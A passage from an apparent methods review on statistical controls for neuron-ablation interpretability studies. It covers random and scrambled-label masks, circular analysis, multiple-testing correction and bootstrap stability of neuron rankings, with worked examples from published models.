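Under the first method, ablating a circuit of heads and blocks removed 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm, so the random baseline alone could not show that the damage was selective. Circuits from different tasks largely contained the same components, with an average Jaccard index (the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union) of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. A block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share it while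 using different neurons inside it. The neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions.

Mask size complicates the result for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour task had about 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits averaged about 1,200, so part of the colour task's gap may reflect size. The addition result is more convincing because its circuit had only about 850 neurons, against an average of 2,400 for the other tasks, and ablating it removed all of the model's accuracy at addition. The circuit for the name task failed the test, since ablating its neurons left accuracy on that task unchanged.

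### How many neurons to ablate

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, show how a specific effect can disappear as the mask grows. They asked models to rate texts as a person with a given background would. To decide how many neurons to study, they masked the k most active neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for eight values of k from 5 to 100, and compared the effect with that of masking equal numbers of random neurons. They measured agreement with human ratings of toxicity and sentiment, and used accuracy on science questions to measure off-target damage.

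At k = 10, masking the selected neurons reduced agreement with the human ratings but barely affected accuracy on the science questions. Random masks had little effect on either. From k = 30 upwards, both kinds of mask substantially lowered accuracy on the science questions. Because k is the number of neurons masked in each of the model's 28 layers, these values correspond to about 280 and 840 neurons, or 0.12% and 0.37% of the total. The paper does not state how many random masks it used at each size, so it is uncertain exactly where general damage begins.

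Han and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B show a more gradual change:

| Neurons ablated | Drop in own domain | Drop in other domains | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

As the mask grows, selectivity rises if measured by the difference and falls if measured by the ratio. The same neurons can therefore look more or less specialized depending on which mask size and measure a paper reports. Under the first method, Li and Subramani's gap for neurons also shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they took the top 30% of units for each prompt instead of the top 10%.

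A study should therefore show the effect on target and off-target tasks over a range of k, with random masks at every size. In the invented model, the experimenter could use 50, 150, 500, 1,500 and 5,000 neurons. The experimenter can build the random masks by shuffling all 100,000 neurons and taking the first 50, the first 150 and so on, with a new shuffle for each mask seed. Each shuffle is a random ranking that can be compared with the selector's ranking at all five sizes.

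Testing five mask sizes and reporting only the one with the highest selectivity would make a useless selector more likely to appear selective by chance. To correct for this, the experimenter can compare the selector's highest selectivity across all sizes with each shuffle's highest across the same sizes. The best evidence for a claim about arithmetic comes from sizes at which ablating the selected neurons does clear damage and ablating random ones does almost none. At 5,000 neurons, about 23% of random masks would contain at least one of the model's five critical neurons, so general damage would already be common.

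## Separating the choice of neurons from the test

Reporting only the best of several mask sizes is an example of circular analysis, in which a researcher uses the same data to choose something and to measure its effect. Choosing neurons and testing them on the same questions is another, and it can greatly inflate the result.

Suppose an experimenter tries 1,000 masks, each of which changes some answers at random but leaves the model's true accuracy at 80%. The experimenter scores each mask on 100 questions, so the standard error of each score is 4 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 standard errors below the average. The worst mask therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 13 points, but its expected score on 100 new questions is still 80%.

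In practice the errors are not independent, because every mask is tested on the same questions and a slightly damaged model mostly repeats its earlier answers. If each mask turns about five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the scores vary by about 3 points, and the worst of 1,000 masks still scores about 9 points below average.

Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for selecting part of the results and testing that part on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some distortions are small.

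They also showed how large the distortion can be. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to choose the voxels (small cubes of the scanned brain) whose activity differed between conditions, and only then split the data into training and test halves. Using these voxels, a simple classifier predicted with over 90% accuracy which judgement people were making. It did equally well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the real scans fell to chance.

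Splitting the data therefore helps only if it happens before the selection. A test is also biased if it only partly overlaps with the selection rule. In a simulation, the team chose voxels that responded more to condition A than to condition D, then compared A with B, although A and B had identical true effects. The comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs. Likewise, an experimenter who chooses neurons for their effect on some arithmetic questions can't use those questions to measure selectivity, because the arithmetic drop is half of that measure.

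### Separate prompts for scoring, tuning and testing

The standard remedy uses three sets of prompts.

1. Divide the prompts into three parts before scoring any neurons. Keep related prompts together, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so that the test doesn't contain near-copies of the scoring prompts.
2. Score and rank the neurons on the first part.
3. Use the second part to choose k, the replacement value and any other settings.
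4. Run the same search for the random masks, with the same rule for picking the best setting.
5. Write down the settings, then test the selected and random masks once on the third part.

If the experimenter sees the final result, changes a setting and tests again, the third part has become tuning data.

When prompts are scarce, the experimenter can use cross-validation, for example by dividing the prompts into five parts, scoring and tuning on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served as the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to start afresh in each rotation. Because the rotations will usually pick somewhat different neurons, the average result describes the selector rather than one particular list of neurons.

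The fourth step matters because searching over settings can make a useless selector look effective. Suppose every setting lowers accuracy by 2 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the largest drop among 36 settings will be about 6 points. Compared with random masks at a single setting, the useless selector will then appear to do three times as much damage. Measuring the chosen setting on fresh test questions removes this bias, but the comparison can still be unfair if that setting works well for the selector and badly for random masks.

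Fixing the settings in advance avoids the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that researchers register their analyses before running them, as psychologists began to do after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

### The best of 36 settings

Eswar and colleagues tuned their refusal experiment heavily, so it is a useful test of how much tuning can matter. They tried six values for the share of weight rows to zero and six for the strength of the penalty that protects rows needed for ordinary text, which gave 36 combinations. For each kind of harmful request, they reported the combination with the highest refusal rate among those where the model refused at most 10% of harmless requests and had a perplexity of 100 or below.

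The team scored the rows on prompts from the training split. But they maximized the refusal rate, which the paper defines as the rate on the 500 harmful prompts in the test split, and the paper describes no separate tuning set. They therefore seem to have used the test prompts both to choose the settings and to produce the headline results.

This does little to weaken the main finding. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate is at most 2.2 points. Even if all 36 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would inflate its refusal rate by less than 5 points on average. The smallest gap between the chosen rows and the layer-matched random rows was 46 points. The paper also lists six combinations for hate prompts, with refusal rates from 61% to 81%, all far above the 39% of the best random mask.

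Tuning matters more for the small gaps between attribution methods. On Qwen3-8B, the best settings for the two main methods, LRP and integrated gradients, gave refusal rates of 66.6% and 66.2% on medical prompts, a difference too small to rank them. On the two smallest Llama models, integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons by 14 to 39 points, which is too much for tuning noise to explain.

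The team ran the layer-matched masks only at the settings that worked best for LRP, which were probably too destructive for random masks on medical and legal prompts. The control that ranks rows by random noise is a fairer comparison because the team tuned it separately. It did best on these two kinds of request when it zeroed 2% of rows, with refusal rates of 12% and 7%, compared with less than 1% for the layer-matched masks. The chosen rows still led by 41 to 62 points across the five kinds of request.

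The results are less clear on SorryBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that was not used in the tuning. The table gives refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Kind of request | Test split, LRP rows | Test split, noise-ranked rows | SorryBench, LRP rows | SorryBench, noise-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82% | 38% | 94% | 78% |
| Crime | 91% | 30% | 86% | 84% |
| Adult | 49% | 5% | 70% | 60% |
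| Medical | 74% | 12% | 30% | 50% |
| Legal | 48% | 7% | 90% | 60% |

On SorryBench, the average gap is only about 8 points, and the noise-ranked rows did better on medical requests. Tuning noise, at less than 5 points, is too small to explain such a large change. More likely, the advantage of the chosen rows depends partly on prompt style, since the team chose them using prompts from the same collection as the test split. SorryBench is also small, with 450 prompts across 45 categories, so some of these rates are based on few prompts. It would also be useful to test feed-forward neurons on prompts from a different source, to show whether they matter for the ability or only for one way of asking about it.

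### Scrambling the labels

A gradient-based selector is almost certain to beat random masks, even on fresh questions. Sorting by gradient will find influential neurons in any network, including an untrained one with random weights. Suppose the scores of 100,000 neurons are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The top 500 will average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean and add up to about 1,450. The total for 500 random neurons will usually be within about 45 of zero. If the damage from an ablation is roughly the sum of the scores, ablating the selected set will do damage about 65 standard deviations above the average for random masks. This advantage carries over to new questions whenever the same neurons stay influential, for example because they have large output weights.

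The shuffled-label control distinguishes what the selector learned from the task and what it would pick anyway. The experimenter scrambles the labels in the calibration data, reruns the whole selector and ablates the neurons it picks. For example, if the selector subtracts each neuron's mean activation on other text from its mean on arithmetic prompts, the experimenter randomly reassigns which prompts count as arithmetic.

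Each scramble gives one mask, and many scrambles give a comparison distribution. If the labels carry no information, the real labelling is equivalent to one more scramble, so the empirical p-value works for scrambled masks as it does for random ones. The extra compute is modest, because the experimenter can save each neuron's score on each prompt and recombine the scores for each scramble. Only the ablations require running the model again.

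Scrambled masks keep the selector's bias toward certain kinds of neurons, which uniform random masks lack. Suppose one neuron scores 0.15 on every one of 1,000 prompt pairs, for a total of 150. Another has scores of +5 and −5 in random order, so its total could easily be about 160 by chance. The real ranking would place the two close together. Randomly flipping the signs of the pairs lowers the first neuron's total to around 5 but typically leaves the second's about as large as before. The scrambled masks therefore contain mostly neurons with highly variable scores, and they measure how much damage ablating such neurons causes.

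How to scramble the labels depends on the selector. With attribution patching, swapping the original and altered prompts in a pair reverses both the activation difference and the gradient, so the score barely changes. The experimenter should instead swap which answer counts as right in a random half of the pairs. A selector that ranks neurons by mean activation on one set of prompts has no labels to scramble, so the closest substitute is to run it on prompts from another task.

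A general preference for active rows can have large effects by itself. Eswar and colleagues also chose rows by how active they were, with the same penalty. Almost none of the chosen rows responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, yet zeroing them cut the refusal rate on hate prompts from 49% to 12%. Someone looking for the rows that produce refusals could easily have concluded from this drop that they had found them.

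*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies both kinds of control to directions in a model's internal signals rather than to neurons. A random direction with matched statistics tests whether any typical direction would change the model's answer, while scrambled labels test whether the fitting procedure produces the effect without real information. The paper's labels are answer options, and scrambling them produced many more distinct pairs of options than the real data contained, so the two datasets differed in more than whether the labels were true. Experimenters who scramble labels for neurons should keep other features of the data the same, such as the number of prompts per label.

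Wilam applied a scrambled-label test to feed-forward neurons. He measured how much more each neuron responds to a Python construct in use, such as a "for" loop, than to the same word in a comment, a string or another role. Shuffling the two labels should leave only noise. For 31 constructs, Wilam compared the overall size of the real difference in one layer with the 95th percentile of the shuffled differences. The real difference was larger for every construct, by a median factor of 10.7 and a minimum of 7.2. A second check compared the real difference with the difference between two halves of the same set of prompts, which should also be only noise. The median factor was 12.8 and the minimum 6.0.

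Wilam treats both checks as gates, so a construct that fails either one gets no further analysis. The checks show that neurons respond to the construct, but the ablation compared the chosen neurons with random sets, not with sets picked using scrambled labels. The selection may therefore favor neurons that matter for Python in general. At the end of training, the neurons that made the lists of many other constructs included up to five times as many of the "for" loop neurons as an even spread would give. Ablating sets picked using scrambled labels, or sets chosen for other constructs, would show how much of the damage comes from these general neurons.

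### Many tests at once

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT language model with random weights. Testing many layers and directions against the sentiment of 300 film-review texts gave some p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

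Testing several tasks, layers or cutoffs in an ablation study raises the chance of a false positive. If a useless selector has a 5% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five tests and 71% with 24, one for each layer of a typical small model.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The experimenter sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure and rejecting nothing further. For example, if an experimenter selects neurons for five abilities and compares each set with 200 random masks, the smallest of the five p-values is compared with 0.05/5 = 0.01.

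| Ability | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1/201 = 0.0050 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Passes |
| Logic | 2/201 = 0.0100 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Passes |
| Translation | 3/201 = 0.0149 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Passes |
| Geography | 8/201 = 0.0398 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Fails |
| Spelling | 61/201 = 0.3035 | None, because the procedure has stopped | Fails |

Without correction, geography would have passed too. The simpler Bonferroni correction holds every p-value to 0.05/5, so translation would have failed.

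Holm's method keeps the chance of passing any useless selector to at most 5%, even when the tests are related, as they are when abilities share neurons. Suppose u of the n selectors are useless. When the procedure first passes one of them, all u are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/u. The chance that at least one of the u has a p-value that low is at most u × 0.05/u, or 5%.

The number of tests also sets the minimum number of random masks. With m masks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). For n tests, this must be at most 0.05/n, so m must be at least 20n − 1. Five tests need at least 99 masks, and a separate test on each of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks needs at least 919. The count n should include every test the experimenter ran, including tests of abilities that the paper leaves out because they found no effect.

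## Resampling calibration data to test the ranking

Even if ablating the 500 selected neurons causes large and selective damage, another sample of calibration prompts might have produced a different list. Random masks and off-target tasks can't reveal this, because those controls test only the one list. Ideally, the experimenter would collect many new sets of calibration prompts and rank the neurons on each. The bootstrap approximates this by resampling the existing prompts.

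### The procedure

For calibration data of n prompts and a mask of the top k neurons, the bootstrap has four steps.

1. Draw n prompts at random from the calibration data, with replacement. Some prompts come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Recompute every neuron's score on this new dataset.
3. Rank the neurons again and record the top k.
4. Repeat at least 100 times.

Resampling takes little compute when the selector averages a score over prompts, as most do. As with scrambled labels, the experimenter can reuse each neuron's saved score on each prompt. For 100,000 neurons and 1,000 prompts, these scores are 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes. Pairs such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =" should be resampled as a unit, because each pair produces a single score.

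Each resample has to repeat every choice that depends on the data. Neural FOXP2 (Saha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a method that tries to make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, has several such choices in its selection rule. It ranks learned features instead of raw neurons, but the rule would work for neurons too. Each feature's score is the product of two numbers. The first is how much more active the feature is on Hindi text than on the same text in English, relative to how much its activity varies. The second is how much a small push to the feature raises the probability of Hindi words over English ones. If either is negative, the score is zero. The method then adds features from the top of each layer's ranking until adding more brings little further gain.

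With this rule, the length of the list can change from one resample to the next. Lists of 20 and 30 features have a Jaccard index of at most 0.67, even if the longer list contains all of the shorter one. A feature whose push has a near-zero effect can also drop from a high rank to the bottom when the sign of the effect flips.

### Measures of stability and their chance levels

| Measure | How to compute it |
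|---|---|
| Overlap with the original list | Share of the original top k that is also in a resample's top k, averaged over resamples |
| Mean pairwise Jaccard index | Jaccard index of every pair of resampled lists, averaged (4,950 pairs for 100 resamples) |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of all neurons in a resample and in the original |
| Selection frequency | Share of resamples in which a particular neuron is in the top k |
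| Sign frequency | Share of resamples in which a particular neuron's score keeps its original sign |

The two frequencies can distinguish neurons that have similar ranks in the original ranking. The previous section compared a neuron that scores 0.15 on each of 1,000 prompt pairs, for a total of 150, with one that scores +5 or −5 at random and totals 160. The steady neuron's total is 150 in every bootstrap resample. The erratic neuron's total has a standard deviation of about 158 across resamples, so it stays positive in only 84% of them.

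Papers use both the overlap and the Jaccard index, which give different numbers for the same lists. If two lists of equal length share a fraction s of their neurons, their overlap is s and their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s). An overlap of 90% therefore corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82.

Both measures also need a chance level. Suppose two random lists each hold a fraction f of N neurons. They share f²N neurons on average, and together they contain 2fN − f²N, so their Jaccard index is about

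f / (2 − f)

| Share of neurons on each list | Expected overlap | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18 |

A Jaccard index of 0.5 is 200 times the chance level for the invented list of 500 neurons, but less than three times the chance level for a list of 30% of the model's neurons.

Even so, random lists are a very weak baseline. Wilam wrote a generator that produces prompts for each Python construct, ran it twice, and took the top 5% of neurons from each set of prompts. Two random lists of this size would share 5% of their neurons. In a network with untrained, random weights, the two lists shared 28%. That network had learned nothing, so the overlap comes from the prompts and the architecture. At the first training checkpoint the overlap was 84%, and 28% is a better baseline for that figure than 5%.

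### Why borderline neurons swap places

Two neurons might have mean scores of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/100), or 0.071. The gap of 0.05 is 0.7 standard errors, so the neurons change order in about 24% of resamples. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, and they change order in about 1%.

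A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic, and may be too low. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the scores of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks vary across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean when they computed each connection's effect exactly, by running the model with that connection altered, and often exceeded the mean when they used a gradient-based estimate. If the two neurons' scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.5, their order would change in 36% of resamples with 100 prompts and 13% with 1,000.

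Many neurons sit this close to the cutoff. If the scores of the 100,000 neurons follow a standard normal distribution, the top 500 are those above 2.58, and about 290 neurons score within 0.1 of that cutoff. The scores of the 500th and 501st neurons differ by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation. The table shows what happens when resampling adds random error to every score.

| Size of the error, relative to the spread between neurons | Rank correlation over all neurons | Neurons replaced in the top 500 | Jaccard index |
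|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 58 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 168 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation stays near 1 because it covers all 100,000 neurons, of which only 500 are selected. An error that barely changes the overall order can still replace a third of those 500. Reducing the larger error to the smaller one takes nine times as many prompts.

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, found this boundary effect in a study of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They wanted to fine-tune only the most important parts of an 8-billion-parameter model, so they scored each part by how much of the right answer came back when they restored its original output in a run on an altered prompt. When they repeated the scoring with a different seed, the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.999, but the two lists of selected heads had a Jaccard index of only 0.560, so they shared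 about 72% of their heads. Ha Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to heads with similar scores near the cutoff. A few parts with very large scores could also bring the correlation close to 1, because Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves.

The lists of MLP blocks had a much higher Jaccard index, 0.967, but the model has only 36 such blocks. Two lists would have this index if they shared 29 blocks and one list had a single extra. Each list would then hold about four-fifths of all the blocks, and two random lists of that length would have a Jaccard index of about 0.7.

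Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, tested how stable their lists of selected feed-forward neurons were. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and selected the neurons whose classifier weight was positive and far above the layer's average (three standard deviations in the main experiments). They later fine-tuned these neurons to make the models refuse harmful requests. When they retrained the classifier on the same prompts with a different random seed, the lists had a mean Jaccard index of 0.768 across ten models (range 0.633 to 0.905). When they changed the source of the harmful prompts instead, the mean was 0.902.

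Oddly, a new seed changed the lists more than new data did. The dataset comparison kept the harmless prompts and the classifier's set-up, probably including its seed, so its two runs had a lot in common. A linear classifier of this kind usually has a single best solution, which the seed should not affect. The seed's effect suggests that training stopped early, or that many sets of weights separated the prompts equally well, which is likely when a layer has thousands of neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to redundant neurons and to neurons near the threshold, which is plausible and could be tested by checking the weights of the neurons that changed. A run with a new seed and new prompts would probably give a lower overlap than either comparison.

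### Bootstrap, subsets, halves and fresh prompts

The bootstrap is one of several ways to compare rankings, and they don't all add the same amount of noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of a neuron's score across prompts. If the score is an average over independent prompts, the difference between the neuron's two scores has the following variance.

| Comparison | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|
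| Two fresh sets of n prompts | 2σ²/n |
| Two bootstrap resamples | 2σ²/n |
| A bootstrap resample and the original data | σ²/n |
| Two halves of the data | 4σ²/n |
| A subset of m prompts and the full set of n that contains it | σ²(1/m − 1/n) |

The best test compares the lists from two fresh calibration sets, because it shows how much the list would change if another team repeated the work with its own prompts. Comparing two bootstrap resamples involves the same amount of noise, but comparing a resample with the original set involves less. With the smaller error in the earlier table, a resample's list has a Jaccard index of 0.79 with the original list, while the lists from two resamples have an index of about 0.72 with each other. A paper should therefore state which comparison it made.

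Split halves share no prompts, so a chance feature of one half cannot carry over to the other. But each half contains half the data, so the lists computed from the halves look less stable than the one the study used. The experimenter can repeat the split many times to avoid depending on one division. A fresh set of prompts from another source also tests whether the ranking depends on prompt style.

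Testing a ranking on nested subsets of the calibration data makes it look more stable than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, used nested subsets to measure how many prompts their selector needs. The selector scores each feed-forward neuron by how strongly its output points in the same direction as the whole layer's output, and lowers the score of neurons that do so inconsistently. They ran it on 378 Python programming problems with Qwen3-4B and took the top 1% of neurons in each layer, about 97 of 9,728. They then ranked the neurons on smaller sets of problems, each contained in the next, and compared each resulting list with the one from all 378.

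| Problems | Jaccard index with the full list | Noise in this comparison | Noise between two separate sets of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.31σ | 0.45σ |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.13σ | 0.20σ |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.09σ | 0.14σ |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.05σ | 0.10σ |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.03σ | 0.08σ |
| 378 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.07σ |

The last row is 1.00 because it compares the full list with itself. In the row above it, the 300 problems are also among the full 378, so the noise is about a third of what two separate sets of 300 would give. This overlap makes the index rise towards 1 as the subset grows, even if the full list is itself unreliable. At 100 problems, two separate sets would give 1.65 times as much noise as the table's comparison. The number of swapped neurons grows roughly in proportion to the noise, so two separate sets of 100 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.7 instead of 0.82. Wang and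 colleagues also drew the subsets with a single seed, so the table can't show how much the figures for 10 or 50 problems depend on which problems were drawn.

Their result is still useful as a lower limit on the data a selector needs. The list made from ten problems shared only about 73% of its neurons with the full list, even though the comparison favoured it. Several studies in the earlier sections scored neurons on a few prompts or a single short passage.

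### Neurons that are nearly tied

The bootstrap can overstate how stable a ranking is, especially for neurons with almost equal scores. If two neurons have the same true mean, each would come first in half of fresh samples. But every resample is drawn from the original sample, so whichever neuron leads there tends to keep its lead. On average it stays ahead in 75% of resamples, and in one case out of ten it stays ahead in more than 95%. More prompts don't help, because the observed gap between tied neurons shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

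The same thing can happen to a whole list. If the scores of 100,000 neurons are independent noise, the top-500 lists from two separate samples share two or three neurons, or 0.5%. A bootstrap resample shares about 23% with the original list, and two resamples share about 10% with each other. The 23% overlap is 46 times the level for random lists, even though the scores contain no signal.

To guard against this, the experimenter can bootstrap a ranking made from scrambled labels, which gives the overlap the procedure produces when the labels carry no information. Or they can add a split-half comparison, which would show an overlap near 0.5% in this example.

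Peter Hall and Hugh Miller showed in 2009 that the standard bootstrap can misjudge the uncertainty of a ranking for this reason, and that drawing fewer prompts than the original sample contains can correct the error. If the experimenter draws 100 prompts at a time from a sample of 1,000, whichever of two truly tied neurons leads in the sample stays ahead in about 60% of resamples, which is closer to the correct 50%. But smaller resamples also make comparisons noisier between neurons that really do differ, so they understate how well 1,000 prompts can separate those neurons.

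Another approach is to drop the neurons that come and go. In stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, the experimenter draws many random halves of the data, runs the selector on each half, and keeps only the neurons that appear on at least a share π of the lists. Under certain conditions, the expected number of irrelevant neurons that survive is at most

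q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

where q is the number of neurons on each list and p is the number in the model. For lists of 500 from 100,000 neurons and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 500² / (0.8 × 100,000), or about three neurons. For lists of 5,000 it is about 312.

The conditions are that the selector is equally likely to pick any of the irrelevant neurons and that it does at least as well as random guessing. Real selectors violate the first condition because they favour neurons with large activations or highly variable scores, so some irrelevant neurons would reappear on many lists. The limit of three is therefore a rough guide, and a high selection frequency alone doesn't show that a neuron matters to the task.

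### Prompts that share a template

All the calculations so far assume independent prompts, but many calibration sets come from a few templates with different names or numbers filled in. If a neuron responds to a template's wording, every prompt from that template raises the neuron's score, and resampling individual prompts hides this source of variation.

Wilam's Python prompts show the structure. For a "for" loop, a core fixes the shape of the loop, such as what it iterates over and how many statements it contains. The generator uses eight of the 1,280 possible cores for this construct and places each in 90 different surroundings, with new names and neighbouring code, which makes 720 prompts.

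Suppose a neuron's mean score varies between cores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and between prompts from the same core with one of 0.5. The standard error of its average over all 720 prompts is

√(0.2²/8 + 0.5²/720) = 0.073

A bootstrap that treats the 720 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.020. The two neurons with means of 1.00 and 0.95 would then change order in 4% of resamples, but the true figure is about 31%. Adding more prompts per core hardly reduces the actual error, because nearly all of it comes from having only eight cores.

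The remedy, which Wilam calls the core bootstrap, is to resample cores instead of prompts. In each resample, the experimenter draws eight cores with replacement and includes all 90 prompts of every core drawn. The method is limited when there are few cores, since a resample of eight contains only about five different ones on average. Wilam compared the bootstrap intervals with the differences between two runs of the generator. The intervals were about right for the median construct, but too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of the 188 constructs.

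The two runs of the generator, which Wilam calls twins, have a similar problem. They use the same eight cores with different surroundings, so the 84% overlap between their lists measures only the effect of the surroundings. Resampling the cores lowered the overlap to 74%, but both twins received the same cores in each resample, so even this figure leaves out the difference between lists made from different cores, which Wilam did not measure. Other evidence suggests that the twins are too similar to measure noise, and Wilam takes all intervals from the core bootstrap instead.

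Tokens from the same text cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues penalize inconsistent neurons by an amount that depends on the number of observations, and count each generated token as one. Their 378 programming problems produced 98,560 tokens, or about 260 per problem. Tokens in one answer resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the penalty allows for. It would be up to 16 times larger if all the tokens in an answer carried the same information. Averaging over the tokens of each answer before computing the uncertainty fixes this. For Saha and colleagues' prompts, the unit to resample is the sentence together with all its translations.

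### A hundred resamples of a circuit

Méloux and colleagues carried out the most complete study of this kind. They studied circuits of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so the figures do not transfer directly to neurons. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on the name and date tasks that Shi and colleagues also used, and on a third task in which the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject.

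For each combination, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the full circuit search on each. They also ran it on newly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between the circuits found.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Dates | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
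| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuits depend heavily on which prompts are sampled, while the mechanism as a whole is less sensitive to changes in wording. The first conclusion is well supported, because on four of the eight combinations, two resamples of the same data gave circuits that shared only about 50–60% of their connections.

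The bootstrap was less stable than new data in every case except the perfect scores. This is hard to accept, because two bootstrap resamples come from the same original sample and should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, or less. The two experiments may not be comparable. On the name task with Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from the bootstrap gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, while those from new datasets did so on 15%. Such a large gap between circuits that are supposed to come from the same procedure suggests that something else differed, perhaps their size. With the method's default settings, the circuit for this task has only seven connections and an error of 65%, close to the bootstrap figure.

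Small circuits also make the Jaccard index very coarse. Replacing one connection out of seven lowers it from 1 to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement comes from a circuit with a single connection. In a list of 500 neurons, one swap lowers the index only to 0.996.

The choice of analysis settings mattered as much as the data. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying the attribution method, how they combined scores across prompts, and the replacement value. On the date task, one setting found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections but had almost the same error, at 19% and 20%. On the name task, a circuit of nine connections and one of six had only one connection in common.

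Varying many settings and the resampling at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for the date task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and only seven appeared in more than 80%. These selection frequencies are more informative than any one circuit because they identify the few connections that recur under most of the analyst's choices.

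For neurons, the effect of the settings varies a lot. Wilam scores each neuron relative to its normal activity at the same kind of position in a text. When he defined those positions more coarsely, the new lists shared 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals. Depending on the definition, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between the twins for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs. Wang and colleagues varied the starting assumptions of their statistical model over a wide range and found almost no effect, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.98 for the top 1%. Those assumptions matter little once there are many observations, so this result doesn't show robustness to other choices, such as which tokens to score.

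Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They describe the figure as tentative. Among their own results, only the circuit with one connection meets this criterion.

For lists of neurons, a fixed threshold of 0.8 is strict. It allows only about 11% of the neurons to differ between two lists, so the invented ranking with a rank correlation of 0.99 would fail. But an experimenter can raise the index by choosing a longer list. With ten problems, Wang and colleagues' Jaccard index was 0.58 for the top 1% of neurons and 0.67 for the top 10%. The experimenter should therefore fix k before running the bootstrap, and report the index for several values of k beside the figure for scrambled labels.

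## What a stable ranking does and does not show

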